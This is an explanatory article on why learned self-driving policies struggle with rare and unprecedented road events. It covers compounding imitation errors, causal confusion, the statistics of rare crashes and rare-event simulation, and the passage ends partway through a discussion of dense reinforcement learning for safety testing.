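# Preparing Self-Driving Cars for Rare and Unprecedented Events

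## What is an unprecedented driving event, and how does a car learn to drive?

A self-driving car can travel without a person steering, braking or watching the road. Cars with nobody at the wheel run mainly as taxis in a limited number of cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened the first such service in 2020 and has the longest record. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports well over 100 million driverless miles.

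The software in these cars learns largely from driving logs, which are recordings of real drives with the sensor data and usually the positions of other road users. Most of each log is uneventful. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic search over 6,391,012 miles of logs for *WOD-E2E*, a public collection of difficult recordings from Waymo. The search looked for demanding situations such as roadworks, debris and cars that cut in, and it returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. Engineers call this remainder the long tail, meaning many kinds of event that are each very rare but together happen regularly.

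### Three grades of novelty

The long tail in a driving log includes only the rare events that somebody has recorded. An event can be new to three different degrees relative to the logs a developer has.

A recorded rare event is a type of event that appears only a few times in the logs. One example is furniture lying on the road, which appears in Waymo's recordings.

A new combination is an arrangement of familiar elements that does not appear in the logs. A developer may have thousands of recordings of cones, police cars and closed lanes, but none of a police car blocking a roundabout exit while cones lead traffic round the wrong way. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) separates known objects in unusual places, such as a tree in the middle of the street, from known objects in unusual numbers, such as the crowd at a demonstration.

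An unprecedented event is a kind of event that no available driving log contains. For example, a delivery drone might lose power and come down in a traffic lane, in front of a car whose developer has never recorded anything like it.

The available remedies depend on the grade. For furniture on the road, the developer has examples labeled with the correct response, and can search for more of them or give them more weight in training. The developer has no example of the roundabout, but has seen all of its elements and can combine them in a simulator. The developer has no example of the drone either, and can't simulate the scene because nobody has thought of it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) makes a similar distinction. Its "known unknowns" are new cases close enough to old ones that the right answer carries over automatically. Everything else is an "unknown unknown",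 and the paper says it is less clear how to handle those.

The boundaries between grades depend on how finely one describes an event. No two moments of driving produce identical camera images, so every event is new if described in enough detail. But a drone lying in the lane can also be described simply as an obstacle, and a car that brakes for any solid object will cope with it. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) makes this point about known objects in odd places. Such an object affects a perception model much as an unknown object would if the model's output depends on location, and is not a special case otherwise.

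Novelty is also different from danger. A pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car is a danger, but developers know this risk well and have often recorded it. A car's first trip onto a freeway is new but adds no particular risk of collision.

### From sensors to steering

A driverless car has cameras, usually radar, and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the classic design, a chain of separate programs processes the sensor data. Perception identifies lanes, signals and objects, such as a van 12 metres ahead and one lane to the right. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

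Such a chain is attractive because engineers can inspect every link. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks. A team may tune its perception program on measures that have little to do with good planning, and each hand-over can discard information that a later step needs. That loss can matter a great deal in unfamiliar events. If perception has no category for a grounded drone, it may pass on a wrong label or nothing, and the planner has no access to the original images.

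An end-to-end model learns several of these steps together, using a training signal that runs from the final path back to the sensor input. Early versions such as PilotNet (2016) mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle. Current models have more structure. UniAD (2023), for instance, still detects objects, tracks them and predicts their motion, but all of these parts are trained to improve the final plan. Most end-to-end models output a trajectory, a series of points for the next few seconds, because other software can check it for collisions before the car follows it. In any design, the driving policy is the learned function that turns what a car senses into a planned path or a control command.

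Waymo describes a system that merges the two designs. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of complicated scenes, such as a vehicle on fire beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder combines both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Training signals flow through the whole model, but it also outputs explicit objects and road maps, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* takes this description as confirmation that Waymo's commercial fleet now runs on a model trained end to end, as Tesla's does.

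### What imitation and reinforcement learning optimise

Most policies begin with imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy what human drivers did in the logs. Take N recorded moments. For moment i, the log supplies an observation oᵢ (camera images, speed, the route ahead) and a target yᵢ, typically the path that the human driver then followed. The policy π proposes its own path π(oᵢ), and a function L measures the gap between the two. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the quantity that training minimises as the average gap:

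(1/N) · Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

Much of the difficulty with rare events follows from the formula. If a kind of event makes up 0.03% of the examples, its errors carry about 0.03% of the weight, so a policy can handle it badly with hardly any effect on the average. An unprecedented event is not among the examples, so the sum has no term for it.

Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The policy drives, nearly always in a simulator, and a reward function grades what happens. With rₜ for the reward at step t, training maximises the expected value of the total over a drive:

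R = Σ γᵗ · rₜ

The factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count a little less. What the car learns depends on what the reward measures. Some developers use the score from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark. It multiplies two pass-or-fail checks (no at-fault collision and no departure from the drivable area) by a weighted average of safe time gaps, comfort and progress, so an at-fault collision makes the whole score zero. The weights are 5 for time gaps, 2 for comfort and 5 for progress, so a car that stays clear of everything but makes no progress still scores 7/12, or 0.58. Reward designers have to decide how high the score for such overcautious driving should be.

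A policy trained by reinforcement learning can discover manoeuvres that no human demonstrated. But training maximises expected reward only over the drives that the simulator produces. If no simulated drone ever falls into a lane, the policy is never rewarded for handling one.

Developers usually train a car by imitation first, to give it basic competence, and then by reinforcement learning. The second step is a form of post-training, meaning any further training after the first large round on logs. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains this order by each method's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from scratch often needs millions of interactions, many of them crashes, while imitation captures normal driving well but cannot by itself keep a car safe when conditions differ from those in the logs. Post-training often includes a penalty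 for straying too far from the imitating policy, so that the car does not lose ordinary driving skill as it learns to earn more reward.

### One cut-in, tested two ways

Developers test a policy in two basic ways before it reaches the road. In a hypothetical recorded drive, a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when a van doing 20 metres per second moves into its lane 12 metres ahead. The human driver brakes at once, at 3 metres per second squared, matches the van's speed and ends up about 8 metres behind it.

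In open-loop testing, the policy receives this recording and proposes a path, which the tester compares with what the human did. If the policy would brake equally hard but one second late, its planned position three seconds after the cut-in is 5 metres from the human's. A different policy would keep its speed and move safely into an empty lane on the left. Its planned position is more than 11 metres from the human's, so measured by distance alone, its error is more than twice the late braker's. Whatever either policy proposes, the next recorded image still shows the result of the human's driving, with a comfortable gap to the van.

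In closed-loop testing, the policy's actions change what happens next. The car that braked late is now less than 3 metres behind the van, and the simulator generates the view from there. The human driver never got that close, so the log contains no such view and no example of how to respond. The van may react too. Small errors that grow in this way are a main reason imitation fails. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that open-loop evaluation never confronts the model with the consequences of its own actions.

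Some tests lie between the two. *DriveE2E* (2025) generates new sensor views as the tested car moves, but all other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Braking late changes the tested car's later position and sensor views, but the van ahead does not react.

The choice of test changes which policy looks best. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven systems and found no significant relation between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's score, which is also open-loop but checks for collisions and progress, predicted closed-loop driving far better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.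 Eight is a small sample, though, and one very cautious system in it fell from third place to fifth once it lost points for driving slowly.

Closed-loop tests are also limited, because someone has to think of each scenario in advance. Bench2Drive, the benchmark behind those driving scores, consists of 220 simulated routes, each built around one difficult scenario.

### Operational design domain and the four areas of ISO 21448

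A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to work, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Until January 2026, Mercedes-Benz sold a system that drove by itself only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 miles per hour. A narrow domain removes many hazards, but only those that somebody foresaw. The drone can still come down on a mapped street in fine weather, well inside the domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety standards should therefore also require an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event takes a car outside its domain with little warning.

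ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), is the main international standard for cases where a car behaves dangerously although nothing has broken. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a failed chip. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises ISO 21448 as sorting every relevant scenario into one of four areas.

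| Area | Scenario | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Keep it that way |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk and change the system until dangerous behaviour is acceptably unlikely |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search for such scenarios, and show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing specific; scenarios that testing uncovers move to area 1 |

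A scenario is called "hazardous" here if it causes the car to act dangerously, so an ordinary road sign can be hazardous, while a violent storm that the car handles safely is not.

Preparing for unprecedented events means dealing with the unknown hazards in area 3. Developers can test a known hazard directly, but for area 3 they can only vary conditions, drive a great deal and infer from what they find how much remains. The risk depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does, as well as on how many scenarios there are. Some unprecedented events will turn out to belong in area 4 because the car happens to handle them well, but nobody can tell which ones in advance.

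The standard does not say to whom a scenario must be unknown. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses situations outside the training data as its example of unknown and unsafe scenarios. Yet Schmidt and colleagues illustrate their own definition with a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images that contains no bad weather. Rain is out-of-distribution for that model, meaning unlike anything in its training data, although every engineer who works on it knows about rain. They also point to a published classification that lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Mercedes had built systems that drove only in traffic jams.

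An event can be unknown only to the model, as rain is here, in which case the developer can add recordings of it to the training data. If the developer has no recordings of an event but a competitor in a snowier city has hundreds, the developer can collect its own or share data. A developer may also have recordings of an event that no engineer has noticed among millions of miles of logs, which is why Waymo needed an automatic search of its own recordings. If an event is unknown to everyone, there are no recordings to collect or share until a car encounters it. Once that car's log reaches its developer, the event is rare but recorded for that company and still unprecedented for the others.

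## Why do policies trained on recorded driving fail in unfamiliar situations?

A policy trained by imitation can fail even in scenes that appear thousands of times in its training logs. Small errors compound, the policy may copy a misleading cue, averaging over the training data hides rare failures, and the logs do not determine what the policy does in situations unlike any they contain. Each problem has its own remedies, but most of these remedies do little for an event that no log contains.

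### Small errors compound

Small errors can grow in closed loop, as they did for the late-braking car in the cut-in example. Steering errors can grow the same way. Logs contain few examples of steering back from the edge of a lane, so a policy that drifts there is more likely to make another error.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 how a policy's mistakes can compound over a drive. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that human drivers recorded. The policy's expected total penalty can then exceed the human's by as much as εT². The policy has T opportunities to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and that mistake can raise the penalty on up to T decisions because it may leave the car in a state that the logs do not cover.

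*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy drives, and an expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would take. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. Because the policy now trains on the states its own driving reaches, the extra cost can grow in proportion to εT.

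With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second), the upper limit for plain imitation is 0.001 × 100² = 10, equivalent to ten completely wrong decisions out of a hundred. For DAgger, it is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, ignoring a constant that does not grow with T. Doubling the length of the drive raises these limits to 40 and 0.2.

The figure of 10 is an upper bound. It follows from assuming only that the policy rarely errs in the situations human drivers encountered, so it allows for the worst possible performance everywhere else. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which mistakes grow in this way, and its formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same ε and T.

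The figure of 0.1 depends on extra conditions: an expert must be able to label any state the car gets into, the policy must be able to reach the same low error rate in those states, and mistakes must be easy to correct. The full limit is uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a slight drift within the lane, u may be around 1. If one wrong action causes a crash that ruins the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again.

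Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that karts can fall off. Policies trained only on a human's laps kept falling, and more laps did not help, because the laps were very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each. Labelling by hand is slow, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies it as the limit on using DAgger at scale. In driving research, the expert that provides the labels is often a program with access to the exact position of everything in a simulated scene.

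More recently, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can avoid the growth with T² if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. The performance gap between learner and expert then grows only in proportion to T, and DAgger-style methods cannot improve on that without further assumptions.

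Steering angles are continuous, however, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) finds that the guarantee depends on a kind of near-exact matching that cannot be achieved with continuous actions. The paper proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with T, even in systems that damp disturbances by themselves. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone, and any policy that copies the expert well destabilises one of them.

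Some policies avoid this result, such as those that carry out several planned actions before taking a new observation. Demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path also help, but recordings of careful drivers stay close to that path.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the recordings by relying on a cue that did not cause the driver's actions, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a policy can reproduce the recorded braking very well by braking when the light is on. When the policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

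De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simple control tasks and video games. They trained one set of policies with the expert's previous action visible in the input and another set without it. Both sets predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When the policies acted on their own, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they had lower prediction error but scored worse.

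De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared policies with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely between runs (a spread of 5.72 around an average of 6.49), so the distance and the interventions are stronger evidence. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for this kind of failure, in which the misleading cue is the expert's previous action.

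*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) identifies a related failure and names it the inertia problem. When a car in the logs is standing still, for example at a red light, it is nearly always still standing a moment later. A policy can therefore learn not to apply the throttle at zero speed, and once it has stopped it may never set off again.

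In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, an automated expert drove for 100 hours in one town and four kinds of weather. The researchers trained one policy on 10 of those hours and another on all 100, then tested both on 25 routes. A drive failed if it ended in a substantial collision or a timeout. On empty roads in the training town and weather, the 10-hour policy completed 97% of drives and the 100-hour policy 96%. In a new town with new weather, the 10-hour policy completed 90.67% and the 100-hour policy 55.33%. The 100-hour policy timed out on 42% of drives there, compared with 4% for the 10-hour policy, but it crashed slightly less often.

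Training on ten times as much data strengthened the false link between being stopped and staying stopped, and tests under familiar conditions did not reveal this. However, the 100-hour policy did somewhat better than the 10-hour one in the new town with familiar weather, at 72% against 66%. All the data came from a single small town, so the extra hours added little variety.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as free space ahead. With 10 hours of data, this raised the success rate on empty roads in the new town and weather from 66% to 90%, though some cars still stopped and did not start again.

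Causal confusion matters most when a policy meets a new combination of circumstances. In ordinary traffic a false cue and the true cause tend to occur together, so relying on the false cue does no harm. For example, a policy may learn to brake when the brake lights ahead come on, because in most recordings the human braked at the same time. That policy will do well in a queue but may drive into a fallen drone on an otherwise empty street. Researchers are still working on the problem. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked to steer the network towards relevant parts of the image. CPO++, a 2026 method from Yang and colleagues, deliberately alters a model's perception and reasoning during post-training to reduce the influence of chance correlations.

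### The average hides rare failures

Imitation learning minimises average error, and rare events contribute little to that average. Suppose a policy's error is 1 unit in ordinary driving and 10 units in the difficult 0.03% of moments that Waymo's reviewers picked out. The average error is 0.9997 × 1 + 0.0003 × 10, or 1.0027. Reducing the error in the difficult moments to 1 unit would lower the average by only 0.0027. Reducing the error in ordinary driving by 0.27% would lower it by the same amount, and developers have far more data on ordinary driving.

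The error rate ε in the bounds above is also an average. A policy that makes the wrong choice in every one of those difficult moments, and nowhere else, has an ε of 0.0003, less than a third of the value in the worked example.

Codevilla and colleagues saw signs of this in their policies, which reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data. When they trained an older, smaller network on the same recordings, it fitted only the parts where the expert was waiting at traffic lights.

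Measuring error by distance adds to the problem, because an error of half a metre towards an empty verge counts the same as one towards a cyclist. Giving rare or dangerous examples more weight can correct for both problems, but only if the logs contain them.

### Nothing fixes the policy's behaviour far from the data

Two policies can both reproduce every recorded action exactly, and so have zero training loss, but behave completely differently in a scene that is not in the logs. The examples alone cannot determine which one a developer gets. That depends on the structure of the network and the training procedure, which usually produce a policy that extends the recorded examples smoothly. Smooth extension often gives sensible actions close to the data, but further away the actions may have nothing to do with safe driving.

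In another experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating an expert that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The policy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, a position absent from the demonstrations, and often stayed stuck there instead of jumping. More demonstrations from the same expert did not help.

A policy does not necessarily become less confident in unfamiliar situations. A simple program might choose between braking and carrying on by multiplying each measurement by a fixed weight and adding the results to get a score z. Its confidence in braking is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A familiar scene with z = 2 gives 88% confidence. A strange scene in which every measurement is twice as large gives z = 4 and 98% confidence, even though it is further from anything in the training data. Large networks are more complicated, but ordinary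 training does not require them to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

### The car's own errors and novelty in the world

A policy can end up in a situation its training data doesn't cover because of its own actions or because of outside events. In the cut-in example, the car braked late and reached a position that was missing from the logs, though the van, the road and the weather were all ordinary. In the falling drone example, the car may be in the middle of its lane at the right speed, exactly where a human would have been, and still face a scene unlike any recording.

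Corrective data deals with the car's own errors. DAgger can collect hundreds of examples of following a van too closely, because the policy produces those situations whenever it drives. It can collect an example of a falling drone only if one falls during a training drive. DAgger therefore adds new positions for the car within the available scenes without adding new kinds of scene.

The two problems can occur together. An odd object may cause a small steering error, which then compounds like any other. A car that recovers well from its own mistakes should therefore do somewhat better in unfamiliar scenes, even if it has learned nothing about what is in them.

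### ChauffeurNet and synthetic mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, addressed several of these mechanisms together. Its driving policy learned from about 30 million examples of human driving, equal to some 60 days at the wheel, and received a simplified top-down drawing of the scene instead of camera images. Even so, when the policy was trained by imitation alone, the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them on narrow streets where it could have passed.

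The researchers then created mistakes that the human drivers had not made. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. The top-down drawings made this easy because the researchers didn't need a new camera image for each position. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers kept these and added penalties for overlapping with another road user or leaving the road. The logs contained no real collisions, so the altered paths gave the policy its only examples of collisions. Altered paths counted for a tenth as much as real ones so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

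ChauffeurNet also erased the car's past positions from half of the training examples, because a policy given them can learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down. It switched off the imitation part of the loss for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and the losses for some supporting tasks.

Bansal and colleagues tested each step in simulation, with 20 variations of every scenario. When the car started off-centre and at an angle before a bend, the imitation-only policy never recovered. With altered paths added, the policy recovered in half of the cases, and the full model recovered in all of them. When approaching a parked car, the full model collided in 10% of cases, while the versions with fewer changes collided in about half. On fixed recordings, however, the imitation-only policy's paths were closer to the human driver's than the full model's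 were. The full model also drove a real car, handling turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

The altered paths move only the policy's own car and leave everything else as the log recorded it, so they prepare the car only for its own errors in known scenes. The remaining failures are consistent with this limit. In novel and rare situations, the model was sometimes too aggressive, for example when it tried to pass a slow vehicle and grazed the edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues thought such cases would need thorough exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

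### How far the failures persist in current models

End-to-end models have grown much larger since then, but compounding error persists. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models that do well on recordings but get worse in closed loop as minor deviations accumulate. *Lao Siji* (2026) finds that near-human scores on the NAVSIM benchmark are only weakly related to closed-loop driving performance.

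*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured the gap between how well models plan and how well they drive on a routine task, turning at junctions. It tested six publicly released models on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real drives as photorealistic scenes. On NAVSIM, the plans of four of these models succeeded in 86–95% of turns. When the same four drove by themselves, they passed 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

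Other traffic had little to do with the failed turns. In nine out of ten, the car hit no other vehicle, and most often it left the road or struck something beside it. Gao and colleagues directly observed one model's errors compounding. Its plan strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when they placed it at the human's recorded positions inside a junction, and in 12% when it drove on from its own positions.

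Small errors in direction mattered most. Turning the car 4 degrees towards each model's weaker side at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. On straight roads, most of the models steered back after similar errors.

DAgger helped a great deal. Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters in the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system not designed for such turns. The model's pass rate in one simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on logs, and to 76% after DAgger. In the two simulators where it had not trained, its pass rate rose from 11% to 56% in one and from 3% to 47% in the other.

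They then tried a method close to ChauffeurNet's, pushing the car off its line at a turn and labelling the way back. The policy trained on this new data corrected 23 of 27 such pushes, while a policy trained for just as long without it corrected 14. But it passed no more turns when it drove undisturbed. The errors that engineers inject may be too different from those a policy makes on its own.

These results mean that a public model's failure in an unfamiliar scene is weak evidence that novelty caused the failure, because the same model may also fail in a familiar scene. The results do not describe commercial fleets, whose cars routinely turn at junctions.

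*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) tested corrective data on both familiar and unfamiliar scenarios, using a camera-based model called SimLingo. Near-collisions were far more common when SimLingo drove than in its training data, and collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes on Bench2Drive. In about 30% of the moments leading up to a crash, the plan recommended by the usual automated expert would still have ended in a collision. Zhong and colleagues therefore simulated each correction a short way ahead and kept only those that avoided the crash.

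Retraining on these corrections doubled SimLingo's score on long routes, from 22 to 44, and raised its success rate on Bench2Drive by 6.2 percentage points. On Fail2Drive, a benchmark of out-of-distribution scenarios, success rose from 55% to 66%. Better recovery evidently helps in some unfamiliar scenes, but the retrained model still failed about a third of the Fail2Drive scenarios.

Learned policies also fail often in tests built around dangerous events. Gao and colleagues cite one test in which UniAD and another end-to-end model, VAD, met a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle on a collision course and crashed in 89% and 93% of runs, respectively. In another, covering 28 kinds of event, the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, while a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81%.

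## Would more driving data solve the problem?

More driving data makes a policy better at handling the kinds of events already in the logs, though each improvement tends to require more data than the last. A new kind of event enters the logs only when it happens near a recording car. Developers need miles both to train a car and to measure its safety, and the number needed for each grows steeply as events become rarer.

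### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If the true rate is p per mile, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, the fleet would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one fatal crash, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate, a method they call the rule of three.

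For 200 million miles, the bound is 3/200,000,000, or 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet that drove 200 million miles without a death would therefore not have shown, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

The same bound applies to any kind of event that a fleet has never encountered. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so if a kind of event happens 1.5 times per 100 million miles, they encounter it about 45,000 times a year. A fleet that drives 200 million miles would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of never encountering it.

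*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, made the classic calculation of how many miles a fleet would need to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human one, if it has no such event at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
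| Its rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove a car's safety before its release. However, Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks to cover 275 million miles.

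*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and similar ones rely on a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the figures in the table. The 275 million miles come from an exact formula, and the two larger figures for deaths assume 96 and 99 deaths during the test, enough for the approximation to work well.

A more serious difficulty is that the safety benchmark changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. The benchmark is also incomplete, because many injuries and crashes go unreported. In addition, developers keep changing their software, so a fleet's total mileage combines miles driven by different versions.

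Waymo has driven well over 100 million driverless miles, more than the 65 million in the last column, so mileage can settle questions about ordinary crashes. But a good crash rate, like a low average training error, can hide failures in situations the fleet has rarely or never encountered.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity itself, apart from the complexity of traffic, is a root cause of the long-tail problem. When dangerous events are very rare, most available data contain almost no information about them, which affects both measurement and training.

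A developer who simulates ordinary traffic to measure how often a driving policy crashes needs a very large number of runs if crashes are rare. If the true probability of a crash is p per run, N runs produce about Np crashes, and that count varies by about √(Np) by chance. The relative error is therefore about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs.

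Rarity makes training even harder than measurement. A learning algorithm changes a network's parameters by following the gradient, the direction of change that would most improve the score, which it estimates by averaging over examples. Suppose each ordinary example pushes a certain parameter up or down by 1 at random, while one example in a million, the dangerous one, always pushes it up by 1. After a million examples, the useful push adds up to 1, and the random pushes add up to about 1,000 in one direction or the other. The useful total grows in proportion to the number of examples and the random total only with its square root, so the two become equal after a trillion examples. If the dangerous event has probability p, learning in this example requires a number of examples proportional to 1/p², while measurement requires a number of runs proportional to 1/p.

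Leaving out the ordinary examples would remove most of the noise. Liu and Feng prove that if the gradients from ordinary examples average to zero and vary as much as those from dangerous ones, leaving out the ordinary examples reduces the variance of the gradient estimate by at least a factor of 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of examples that are dangerous. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance falls at least a millionfold.

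Both assumptions are strong. Ordinary driving teaches things that matter in an emergency, such as how quickly the car stops on a wet road. Liu and Feng also point out that selecting the right examples is difficult. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the policy also has to learn from near misses it handled correctly. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving.

### Making rare events happen more often

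In a simulator, developers can make dangerous events more frequent and then correct the estimated crash rate for the change, a method called importance sampling. If a simulated run x has probability P(x) in natural traffic and q(x) in the altered traffic, a crash in that run counts as P(x)/q(x) crashes instead of one. The average of these counts over all runs, including zeros for runs without a crash, is an unbiased estimate of the natural crash rate.

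If the altered traffic produces the one-in-a-million event in a tenth of all runs, and each of those runs has the same weight, that weight is 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The relative error after N runs is then √(0.9/(0.1 × N)), or 3/√N, so reaching an error of 10% takes 900 runs instead of 100 million.

In practice, the weights vary because nobody can make all dangerous runs more frequent by exactly the same factor. If the altered traffic rarely produces a kind of crash that happens in natural traffic, the few examples that do occur have very large weights and make the estimate unstable.

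An early full-scale attempt shows how much computation this can take. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) recreated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California with six simulated cars. The policy under test drove one car, and the other five imitated drivers in public recordings of that highway. A run counted as dangerous if the tested car came within a very short time of a collision. In each of 100 rounds, a search program ran 5,000 simulations, picked out the most dangerous, and shifted the other cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards them. In the resulting traffic, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

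The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as the original. For one of the rarest events, 100,000 ordinary runs gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14, and the same number of weighted runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9. The gain was modest, and the search had already used half a million runs. O'Kelly and colleagues had limited how far the search could change the traffic, to keep the other cars driving like people and the weights manageable. This limit probably explains much of the gap between their result and the ideal case.

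Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Their simulated traffic behaves naturally nearly all the time, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle posing the greatest threat to the tested car will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, using only moments when a crash was possible within about a second. They call the method "dense" because it deletes the uneventful moments and joins the critical ones together.

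In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version used the same algorithm but deleted 99.3% of the time steps, and it learned to cause crashes, in one case by having three vehicles surround the car.

In the main experiments, Feng and colleagues counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. In the last two settings, a real car drove on a test track, running the open-source driving software Autoware and reacting to virtual traffic.

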